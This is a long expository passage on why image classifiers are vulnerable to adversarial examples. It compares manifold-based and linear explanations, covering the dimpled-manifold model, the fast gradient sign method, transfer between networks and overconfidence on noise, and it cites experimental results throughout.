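Suppose the invented lender has only seen applicants with two years in their present job. On the chart of income and years, these applicants form a horizontal line, which is the manifold. For the applicant with £30,000, the nearest accepted point by L2 distance is still £42,000 and 2.6 years, at a distance of 1.34, but that point is off the line. The nearest accepted point on the line is at £45,000, at a distance of 1.5. The search returns the closer point because the formula gives a change in years the same weight as a change in income, even though years never vary in the data.

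The same comparison works in any number of dimensions. Let $w$ be the gradient of a linear score and $w_M$ the part of it that points along the manifold. Then

$$\frac{\text{distance to the boundary along the manifold}}{\text{distance without the restriction}} = \frac{\lVert w \rVert}{\lVert w_M \rVert}$$

For the lender this ratio is 2.24/2, or about 1.12. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions, the input has $n$, and the gradient points in a random direction, the ratio is about $\sqrt{n/k}$. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 numbers, and Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the manifold's dimension is 43, which gives a ratio of about 59. The nearest input that flips the classifier's decision can therefore lie off the manifold even if the classifier has no special weakness there.

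Training does little to correct this. In a fully connected first layer, gradient descent changes the weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. Any component of the weights orthogonal to all those inputs therefore keeps its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. That component has no effect on natural inputs, but it affects the score once an input leaves the manifold. Haldar and colleagues prove that, in two-layer networks, a gap between $n$ and $k$ increases vulnerability to off-manifold perturbations without changing performance on natural samples.

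An image can also cross the boundary in many directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) attacked each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures repeatedly, requiring every new perturbation to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one perturbation to the next. For a network with ordinary training, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth, and for an adversarially trained one at around the twentieth. Random mixtures of these directions usually reached the boundary at similar distances, so the misclassified inputs are not isolated pockets. If natural pictures of a class vary in about 20 directions, then 50 perpendicular perturbations, scaled to the same length, must have at least 60% of their combined squared length off the manifold.

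Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) obtained the figure of 20 with a method based on nearest neighbours, in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They compared the natural pictures of each CIFAR-10 class with inputs that a network confidently puts in that class. To generate these inputs, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They also computed each set's participation ratio, which is 1 when the images vary in a single direction and 3,072 when they vary equally in all of CIFAR-10's directions. The ratio was about 10 for the natural pictures and about 3,060 for the generated inputs. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were about 20 and more than 130,000.

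The starting noise already varies equally in every direction, so the final images would have a high participation ratio even if the search had barely moved them. Still, the fact that a short move is enough shows that a region the network classifies as "cat" lies close to almost any noise image. The comparison is also between cat pictures that occur and pictures that a network classifies as cats. People also recognise cats in pictures that don't occur, such as those with faint noise added, and that noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. The more direct evidence is that, across 18 networks, those whose classes had fewer dimensions were harder to attack.

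### Measured distances from the manifold

Measuring how far an adversarial example is from the manifold requires knowing the manifold. Stutz and colleagues therefore built a data set, FONTS, whose manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, and a program shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter at random. They attacked 1,000 test images, allowing every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than the 0.007 used in the panda example. For each successful attack, they then searched for the program settings that produced the image closest to the altered one.

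The image on the manifold closest to the altered image was almost always the original letter. The altered image's distance from the manifold was therefore nearly the full length of the perturbation, so the perturbation left the manifold almost at a right angle. For EMNIST, whose manifold is unknown, Stutz and colleagues approximated it with the flat space through an image and its 50 nearest neighbours, and got the same result.

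Both estimates could distort the distance. The search on FONTS kept the letter and the typeface fixed, so a perturbation that turned one typeface into another would have counted as leaving the manifold. On EMNIST, a flat space through 50 neighbours contains blends of characters that nobody would write, and lacks any natural variation that the neighbours don't show. Chance also accounts for much of the right angle, because in a space of 784 dimensions a random perturbation would have about 97% of its length outside any 50 chosen directions.

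Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, measured how much harder an attack becomes when it has to stay on the manifold of natural images. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Slightly changing each number in the code and decoding the result shows the directions in which the image can change while staying on the estimated manifold. At each step of an attack, they kept only the part of the step along these directions or only the part outside them.

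| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Numbers in the code | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.64 | 6.23 | 5.70 |
| Distance needed off the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| On-manifold figure expected for a random gradient | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

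The last row is $\sqrt{n/k}$ from the formula above. The measured distances are similar to it for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and about half of it for MNIST. The attacks left the estimated manifold, and restricting them to off-manifold changes barely weakened them. But the networks were no more sensitive to off-manifold changes than expected by chance, apart from a modest excess on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they were clearly more sensitive to changes along the manifold than expected by chance. Shamir and colleagues themselves note that nearly every vector is almost perpendicular to a manifold with few dimensions.

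The part of a perturbation that lay along the estimated manifold was small but often made sense to a person. When an attack changed the predicted class from 8 to 2, this part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When an attack changed it from plane to ship, this part coloured the grass blue, like the sea. The rest of the perturbation looked like noise and produced most of the change in the scores. The on-manifold part alone produced only 8% of that change on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet.

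The autoencoder locates the manifold only roughly. Its reconstructions differed from the originals by an average L2 distance of 2.1 on MNIST, 7.88 on CIFAR-10 and 38.76 on ImageNet, while unrestricted attacks needed perturbations of only about 1.0, 0.30 and 0.15. The reported mean squared errors imply smaller reconstruction errors, though still larger than the perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The image under attack was therefore well away from the estimated manifold before the attack began. Shamir and colleagues took the natural directions at the reconstruction and assumed that they also held at the original.

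The autoencoders could bias the result either way. The code has 3,584 numbers, far more than Pope and colleagues' 26 to 43 dimensions, so some "natural" directions are probably not natural, which makes the on-manifold attacks too easy. Compression also discards fine detail, so a natural change of texture may count as leaving the manifold. The photographic autoencoders learned from only two classes each, planes and cars for CIFAR-10 and goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet, so they may lack the directions in which a plane could naturally come to look like a bird.

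### The dimpled-manifold picture

Shamir and colleagues based their dimpled-manifold model of the decision boundary on these results. In this model, natural images are like a flat sheet in the middle of a room, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. The network learns a boundary that lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below each cat and rising just above each bowl of guacamole. Everything above the boundary counts as cat and everything below it as guacamole. People usually imagine the boundary as a wall between two clusters of points, as far from both as possible. A network could separate the images on the sheet with a vertical wall that winds between the cats and the guacamole, but on this model it does not learn one.

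During training, the boundary first moves close to the sheet and then bends into shallow dimples around the training examples. Shamir and colleagues compare the bending to light hammer blows on thin metal. Shallow dimples are enough if the score changes steeply in the vertical direction, and gentle bends are easier to learn than sharp ones.

The picture explains several puzzling properties of adversarial examples together. The nearest guacamole photograph may be far away across the sheet, but the region labelled "guacamole" begins just below every cat photograph, so a tiny step down changes the label. The step doesn't look like guacamole because it is perpendicular to the direction of the real guacamole images.

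Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in small networks trained on a line in two dimensions and on a plane in three. For CIFAR-10, where the boundary can't be drawn, they tracked its average distance from test images. The distance fell quickly in the first few rounds of training and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases, though the boundary was already quite close to the images before training, as one would expect in 3,072 dimensions. The model also predicts steep slopes roughly perpendicular to the manifold. The angles measured on real images agree with that, but they agree almost as well with a gradient in a random direction. The model gives a good account of why small steps off the manifold change the classification, but there is much less evidence that training turns the boundary towards the manifold.

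### Diffusion models as the estimate

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise from a random starting pattern in many small steps, and they capture natural images much better than a small autoencoder does. Lorenz, Durall and Keuper (2024) used one in *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* to look for traces of attacks. They ran each image backwards through the model until it became noise, then forwards to reconstruct it. An ordinary classifier trained on the reconstructions could distinguish attacked images from untouched ones and several kinds of attack from each other. Adversarial images therefore differ systematically from natural ones, which is evidence that they are improbable as a group. The result does not show how far they are from the manifold, because a detector can succeed by using any consistent difference.

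*GeoDetect* (2026) detects attacks on networks that connect images with text by examining the embedding, the list of numbers into which the network converts an image. Attacks shifted embeddings towards directions that are rare among the embeddings of clean images. But the attack changes the embedding through the network, so an unusual embedding can come from a much less unusual image.

Some defences add noise to a suspicious image and let a diffusion model clean it. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, found that this moves an attacked image further from the original, whereas the projection on FONTS returned the original letter. On CIFAR-10, the standard procedure increased the average L2 distance from 1.08 to 3.64. Visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796, on a measure where identical images score 1. As a group, though, the cleaned images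 resembled unattacked images more than the attacked ones had.

Most of the movement came from the random noise that the procedure adds. When Yuezhang and Wei kept that noise fixed, images that started within about 1.0 of each other ended up within 0.24, and stronger compression was associated with more genuine resistance to attack. They attribute the compression to off-manifold directions and find that the models largely preserve changes along the manifold. This supports the view that ordinary perturbations are mostly off the manifold. But because the added noise is random, the same attacked photograph can end up at many different natural images, so it doesn't belong to any single one.

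### Errors on the manifold

If adversarial examples existed only off the manifold, a classifier that received only natural inputs would be safe from them. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using data whose manifold they knew exactly. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions, on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to identify the sphere. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million.

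Then they attacked it, returning the altered point to its own sphere after every step, so every altered point stayed on the manifold and kept its true class. The attack still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

A theorem explains how errors can be so rare and so close. If the classifier gets a fraction $p$ of the inner sphere right, with $p$ at least one half, the average distance $d$ from a random point to the nearest error satisfies

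$$d \leq O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$, and $O$ allows for a constant factor. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface is close to its equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole. Suppose all the errors are in a cap around one pole, the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points on average. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins only about 0.10 above the equator, so most points are close to its edge. Cutting the errors to one in a million raises that height only to about 0.21.

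The spheres refute the claim that adversarial examples have to be off the manifold, but they are weaker evidence about the adversarial examples of image classifiers. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a space of 500, which leaves one direction off it, whereas an ImageNet picture has more than 100,000 such directions. When Gilmer and colleagues repeated the experiment in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack found no errors, and Pope and colleagues' estimates of the dimension of image data are all below 50. The theorem also doesn't explain why errors are so close to handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors covering 1% of MNIST at an average distance of 6.59, while the errors of a real network with a 0.7% error rate were at 1.3, so a network could make as many mistakes and be far harder to attack.

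Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold errors for images by changing the latent code of a generative model instead of the pixels. The resulting images included an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. They found these errors much harder to obtain than regular adversarial examples, and regard them as ordinary failures to generalise, meaning mistakes on natural inputs that the training data did not cover.

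Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, argue that on-manifold attacks are more powerful. They also searched through the code of a generative model and compared the result with that of an ordinary attack on pixels. The table gives the percentage of test images the classifier still got right.

| Training | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
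|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | on pixels | 3.92 | 5.39 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | through the generative model | 10.74 | 3.41 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial | on pixels | 95.51 | 50.18 | 38.88 |
| Adversarial | through the generative model | 15.53 | 8.51 | 7.23 |

Against classifiers with ordinary training, the on-manifold attack was stronger only on CIFAR-10, and only slightly. It was much stronger against adversarially trained classifiers, so their training had protected them against little besides small pixel changes. But the attacks were not equally constrained, because Xiao and colleagues set no limit on how far the on-manifold attack could move an input in pixels, and a small change to the code can change the picture a great deal. Their results show that a natural-looking input can fool a classifier, but not that a minimal perturbation is likely to be natural.

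Another of their experiments did limit the L2 distance. It allowed changes either in the 500 directions in which the CIFAR-10 training pictures vary most or in the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell to 12% in the high-variation directions and to 22% in the low-variation ones. This contradicts the idea that networks are mainly sensitive where natural images do not vary. However, the space of the 500 high-variation directions overestimates the manifold of natural images, since most combinations of those directions would not make a natural picture.

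Researchers can also use diffusion models to generate, from scratch, pictures that a classifier gets wrong. *NatADiff* (2025) steers the generation towards the region where two classes meet. Requiring inputs to be natural would not exclude such errors, just as it would not exclude the applicant who really does own two more pets.

### Possible worlds and printed pictures

Browne and Swift reject the claim that adversarial images fail as explanations because they don't come from any possible world. They grant that a camera would almost never produce such precise noise by accident. But people see manipulated images every day, and it seems odd to call them all impossible. Browne and Swift also cite experiments in which people printed adversarial images and photographed them with low-quality cameras, and the photographs still fooled the networks. Whether or not such images arise by chance, someone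 can deliberately place them where a classifier will process them.

The printed pictures show that adversarial images are physically possible. A print passes through ink, lens blur and sensor noise before it becomes a new set of pixel values, so the attack cannot depend on exact values that exist only in a file. But physical impossibility was never a good objection to adversarial images, because a screen can display any list of pixel values within the allowed range. Wachter and colleagues need to claim instead that the image is improbable or off the manifold, and a photograph of a doctored print can be both.

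However, the probability of an adversarial image depends on the setting. Such images practically never occur among holiday photographs, but they may be common among the images that reach a security system with determined opponents. Browne and Swift's reply works if the relevant inputs are those a classifier will actually receive, whereas Wachter and colleagues have in mind the inputs it would receive if nobody tampered with them. No attacker can produce the law student with a race of −0.3, so in that case one can apply the demand for a possible world without estimating a manifold.

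Lewis's theory supports Wachter and colleagues less than their phrase suggests. "Had the pixels been these, the label would have been gibbon" is true because, in a possible world much like ours, someone has edited the picture of the panda. In the nearest world where the loan applicant earns £45,000, she has had a pay rise. Both worlds are possible, but only the applicant's new record was produced in the same way as the classifier's training data.

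## The linear account: many tiny changes that add up

Shifting each pixel by 0.007 changed a classifier's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon", although random changes of that size rarely affect a label. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the difference to the way small changes add up over thousands of pixels. They rejected the explanation in an earlier paper, which two of the three researchers had co-written.

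### Pockets of error

In that earlier paper, Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. They compared them with the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a real number picked at random is almost never rational. Misclassified images might likewise lie close to virtually every test image and still almost never appear in a test set. They offered this only as a possible explanation and admitted that they did not know how often such images occur.

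The comparison cannot be exact, because a network's scores vary continuously with the input. If an image gets the wrong label by a clear margin, every image close enough to it gets the wrong label too, so the pockets must have some size, however small.

Pockets of adversarial examples fit a function whose output changes sharply between neighbouring inputs, and Szegedy and colleagues called a network's output highly non-linear. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They pointed out that large limits do not prove that adversarial examples exist, because a limit shows only the most a network might magnify a change.

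One of their own results fits poorly with the idea of pockets. Three of their six digit classifiers were linear, and the search fooled those too. Fooling the most accurate of the three took an average change of 0.062 per pixel, compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for two networks with two hidden layers. In a linear classifier, the inputs assigned to a class form a single region with flat sides, so there can be no pockets.

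### The derivation

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore started from a linear score, $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, where $w$ lists the weights and $b$ is a constant. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ gives

$$s(x + \eta) = s(x) + w^\top \eta$$

The last term is the dot product of the weights and the perturbation, which is each pixel's change multiplied by that pixel's weight, summed over all pixels.

Suppose that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$, which is a limit on the L-infinity distance. The way to raise the score as far as possible is to raise every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lower every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$. Every product is then positive, and

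$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs. Adding pixels does not increase the L-infinity distance, but it does increase the change in the score. With enough pixels, a change too small to see in any one of them can move the score a long way.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose this limit because an 8-bit image file discards differences below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than that. This reasoning is sound for a single pixel but not for a whole picture. Rounding errors have unrelated signs and mostly cancel across the picture, whereas the signs of $\eta$ all match those of the weights, so their effects add up.

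The same reasoning explains why random noise has so little effect. If each pixel moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, the average change in the score is zero, and with weights of equal size a typical change is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The matched perturbation moves the score $\sqrt{n}$ times as far, which is 388 times for an ImageNet picture and 28 times for an MNIST digit. This roughly fits Szegedy and colleagues' comparison on MNIST, in which noise about sixteen times as large as the adversarial perturbations still left half the digits correctly classified. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, call this accumulation of small changes the "brand mark of adversarial noise".

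### One picture under three distances

A hypothetical classifier for pictures of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, has 9,999 weights of size 0.01 and one of size 0.05, some positive and some negative. It gives a picture a score of −2 and switches class at zero, so the perturbation must add 2 to the score.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues give a general rule for how much an attack of a given size can achieve. For a linear score, the smallest sufficient distance is the missing score divided by a measure of the weights. That measure is the sum of their absolute values for L-infinity distance, the square root of the sum of their squares for L2, and the largest absolute value for L1. The lender's weights of 2 and 1 and missing score of 3 give 3/3, 3/2.24 and 3/2, the same distances of 1, 1.34 and 1.5 as before. For the picture, the rule gives the first three rows of this table.

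| Distance | Measure of the weights | Smallest distance | Change to an ordinary pixel | Change to the heavy pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 100.04 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| L2 | 1.001 | 2.00 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| L1, ignoring the brightness range | 0.05 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| L1, within the brightness range | – | 196 | 1 for 195 pixels, 0 for the rest | 1 |

Under L-infinity distance, every pixel changes by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps. Under L2 distance, each pixel changes in proportion to its weight, so the heavy pixel changes five times as much as the others, but the others change by almost exactly as much as under L-infinity.

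L1 distance counts a unit of change equally in every pixel, so the solution with the smallest distance changes only the heavy pixel. That pixel would have to change by 40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If values must stay within that scale, and every pixel starts at the end that gives it full room to move, the heavy pixel contributes only 0.05. The remaining 1.95 takes another 195 pixels, each switching completely between black and white. If every pixel starts at mid-grey instead, each can move only half as far, and the total number of pixels rises from 196 to 396.

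*Mind the box* (2021) explains why the brightness range matters most for L1. Its attacks allow a total L1 change of 12, while the usual limits are 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. As a result, many more of the perturbations within the L1 limit would push some pixel out of range.

In this picture, L1 distance hardly favours a sparse change. The perturbation that alters all 10,000 pixels has an L1 distance of 200, only 2% more than the one that alters 196. The 195 ordinary pixels are also an arbitrary choice, since any others with enough room to change would work as well. Wachter and colleagues preferred L1 because it tends to change few features, but L1 can do that only where a few features have enough weight and room to make up the difference.

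The example also shows how a classifier can be confident in a wrong answer. The logistic function, $1/(1 + e^{-s})$, is a common way to turn a score $s$ into a probability. At a score of −2, the classifier gives the target class a probability of 12%, so it is 88% confident in the original class. A shift of 0.02 per pixel raises the target class to 50%. A shift of 0.04, or about ten brightness steps, raises it to 88%, which makes the classifier as confident in the wrong class as it was in the right one. A shift of 0.06 raises it to 98%.

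### Deep networks

A deep network has no single list of weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues used the gradient at the input instead:

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $J$ is the loss that training lowers, which is high when the network gives the true label $y$ a low probability, and $\theta$ is the trained weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the loss responds to a change in each pixel, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. It needs one gradient, whereas the search of Szegedy and colleagues solves an optimisation problem for each image. The panda perturbation came from this method.

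For a linear classifier with two classes, the result is exactly the most damaging perturbation within the limit. For a deep network, it is close to the most damaging one only if the loss is nearly linear over a step of that size. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the loss often is, because engineers choose units that behave almost linearly. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, passes on a positive sum unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums. Older sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, but practitioners tune networks to keep them mostly in the nearly straight middle section. On the linear account, the same near-linear behavior that makes networks easier to train also makes them easier to fool.

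A ReLU network is linear in pieces: it divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*). This alone does not justify the method, because even a small step could cross many regions with different weights.

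The linear account has firmer mathematical support for networks with random weights, which is how networks start out before training. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, prove that one step along the gradient flips the sign of such a network's output with a probability that approaches one as the input dimension and the width of the layers grow, even though the step becomes vanishingly short relative to the input. Their proof works however fast the width grows, and it requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the input. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) adds that, for two-layer ReLU networks, a step in a direction that does not depend on the input would also flip the sign, as one would expect if the network behaved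 like a single linear classifier. But training changes the weights, so these theorems cannot settle how trained networks behave.

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that, after a small adversarial step, the scores of networks trained on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet stayed close to those of a linear approximation. But the networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) treats a similar finding as a refutation of the linear account.

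The change in the score, $\epsilon m n$, grows in proportion to $n$ only if the weights stay the same size as inputs are added. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that engineers set the size of a network's initial weights in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, because otherwise the output of each unit would grow with the number of its inputs. The change in the score then grows as $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. They prove this for most common kinds of ReLU network at the start of training.

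To see whether it lasts, they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 pixels a side to as many as 256 by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained a network at each size. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same, but the sum of the gradient's absolute entries grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became easier to fool. Strong enough adversarial training removed the trend. This is good evidence for the linear account, because only the number of terms in the sum had changed, not the rest of the task.

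The trend is less clear-cut with real photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution pictures to four sizes and trained 192 networks, each on one size. Smaller perturbations were consistently enough to fool the networks trained on larger pictures. In one setup, which identified vegetable seeds and had a denoising filter in front of the network, the typical change per pixel needed to fool the network on 90% of pictures fell from about 0.0084 at 64 pixels a side to 0.0042 at 400. That is a twofold fall, whereas the $\sqrt{n}$ rule predicts a sixfold one. The paper leaves open whether the trend comes from the design of the networks or from the geometry of high-dimensional data.

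### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their method, which needs little computation, as evidence for the linear account. The softmax classifier in the table below is a linear classifier that turns its scores for several classes into probabilities that add up to one.

| Classifier | Data | $\epsilon$ | Error on perturbed images | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
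| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The linear classifier made the most errors, as expected if linear behaviour causes them. However, a shift of 0.25 is about 64 brightness steps, far more than an image file discards, so the argument about precision does not apply to the MNIST results. Goodfellow and colleagues justified those results separately, noting that each MNIST pixel essentially records ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits easily.

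They also trained logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% on digits perturbed with $\epsilon = 0.25$. Since the weights are the same for every input, adding a single pattern makes the classifier label 3s as 7s, and subtracting it makes the classifier label 7s as 3s. The pattern consists of the signs of the classifier's weights, yet people cannot recognise any part of a 3 or a 7 in it.

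Goodfellow and colleagues looked for pockets by moving one picture of a 4 along the direction their method gave, with $\epsilon$ running from negative to positive values. A pocket would have appeared as a short interval of wrong labels with correct labels on both sides. The scores for the ten digits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends. The maxout network labeled the digit correctly only in a narrow range around the original, and beyond that it gave wrong labels over long, unbroken stretches. A test of one picture along one line cannot rule out pockets elsewhere, but it shows that this direction leads into a broad region of error.

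If direction is what matters, lengthening a perturbation should make it work on more classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues had already split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. Perturbations made for one network, with an average size of 0.062 per pixel, produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the other. When they stretched the same perturbations to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that size produced 2.7%.

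The direction need not be exact either. If the network is close to linear, any perturbation whose dot product with the gradient is positive raises the loss, and it changes the label if it is long enough. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) looks for several perpendicular perturbations of limited length that each raise the loss by a given amount. For a linear score, if the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary has length $d$, then by Pythagoras's theorem perturbations of length $d\sqrt{k}$ can reach it in up to $k$ perpendicular directions. In the invented picture, the shortest has length 2, so perturbations of length 6, or about 0.06 per pixel, can reach the boundary in up to nine perpendicular directions.

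### Agreement between classifiers

Different classifiers often misclassify the same adversarial example and give it the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because neural networks resemble the linear classifier one would get from the same training data. Linear classifiers trained on different samples of digits have similar weights, so the same perturbation works on them. They thought that pockets could not easily explain the shared errors, because they saw no reason why separately trained, highly non-linear functions would have pockets in the same places.

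Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by making adversarial examples for a maxout network and giving them to two shallow classifiers: a softmax classifier and a radial-basis network, which is much less linear because it measures how close an input is to stored points. When the maxout network was wrong, the softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 54.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 16.0%. They noted that the gap mostly reflects how often each classifier errs. Among the examples that both classifiers in a pair got wrong, the softmax classifier agreed with the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the radial-basis network 54.3%.

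The difference is clear and in the predicted direction, but 54.3% is still high for a classifier that was supposed to be non-linear. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that the radial-basis network has a strong linear component of its own, and they claim only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of the agreement. The agreement may also be high because some digits resemble each other, so that any classifier that misreads a damaged 4 is likely to choose 9.

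Szegedy and colleagues' results also support the resemblance between linear classifiers and networks with hidden layers. Perturbations made for one of their linear classifiers, with an average size of 0.14, fooled the two networks with hidden layers on 48.1% and 47% of the digits. Random noise of size 0.3 fooled them on only 5% and 4.3%.

Larger networks seem to have less in common. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compares the gradients of several image networks and finds them almost perpendicular, with cosines close to zero. If the networks all resembled one linear classifier, their gradients should point in similar directions. A small cosine may still matter, because two random directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would be well above chance, but a perturbation made for one network would then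 have to be about twenty times as long to have the same effect on another. The linear account can therefore explain why large perturbations transfer between such networks, but it has more trouble explaining why the smallest ones do.

Two further experiments tested the idea that errors are quirks of individual networks. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks should cancel such quirks, but the group still misclassified 91.1% of adversarial examples. Even when the examples were made for just one of the twelve, the group misclassified 87.9% of them.

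In the other experiment, Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on altered digits. When they added random noise of up to 0.25 per pixel, the error rate on adversarial examples stayed at 86.2% for one kind of noise and 90.4% for another. When they trained on examples made with the fast gradient sign method, the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This difference is expected from the dot product, since random noise barely changes the score and so leaves little for training to correct.

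The drop to 17.9% also shows that deep networks are not necessarily vulnerable, even if the linear account is correct. Unlike a linear classifier, a network with a large enough hidden layer can keep its score constant around each training image and still give different images different scores, but ordinary training does not require this.

### Confidence far from the data

Radial-basis networks are the main contrast to linear models in the 2014 paper. The simplest radial-basis unit outputs $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2}$, which is 1 when the input $x$ equals the stored point $\mu$ and falls towards zero as $x$ moves away from $\mu$ in any direction, at a rate set by the constant $\gamma$. A linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves further in one particular direction.

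Goodfellow and colleagues gave a shallow radial-basis network adversarial digits with $\epsilon = 0.25$, and it got 55.4% of them wrong. But its average confidence in the wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. They called such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that the networks lose confidence on inputs that fool them. However, the units respond only near their stored points and generalise poorly. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper networks with similar units, but those that resisted perturbations failed to fit the training data.

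They then gave the classifiers pure random noise, drawing each value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 50%.

| Classifier | Trained on | Errors on noise | Average confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxout network | MNIST | 98.35% | 92.8% |
| Softmax, no hidden layers | MNIST | 59.8% | 70.8% |
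| Radial-basis network | MNIST | 0% | – |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 93.4% | 84.4% |

The errors were lopsided. The maxout network labelled 45.3% of its false digits "5" and none of them "8".

These noise inputs are not possible MNIST images, because only about a third of their random values lie between 0 and 1, the range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues used smoothed noise that stayed within this range. Their MNIST network averaged 46.3% confidence on this noise, against 99.1% on real digits, but their CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5%, not far below its 94.9% on real photographs. When they searched for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel that would raise confidence, the average reached 100% on both datasets, although the results still looked nothing like digits or photographs.

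Hein and colleagues also proved that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far from the data. Multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the network has only finitely many linear regions, the line eventually enters one and never leaves it. From there, every class score changes at a constant rate, so the class whose score grows fastest has a steadily growing lead, and its probability approaches one. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical weights in a region. Hein and colleagues proved that radial-basis networks instead give every class nearly the same probability far from the training data.

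The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, but networks can become highly confident after only modest scaling. For half of the random inputs, multiplying by 1.5 or less made the digit network 99.9% confident, while the CIFAR-10 network needed a factor of about 8. When Hein and colleagues then cut the values back to the permitted range, the digit network was still more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the inputs, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

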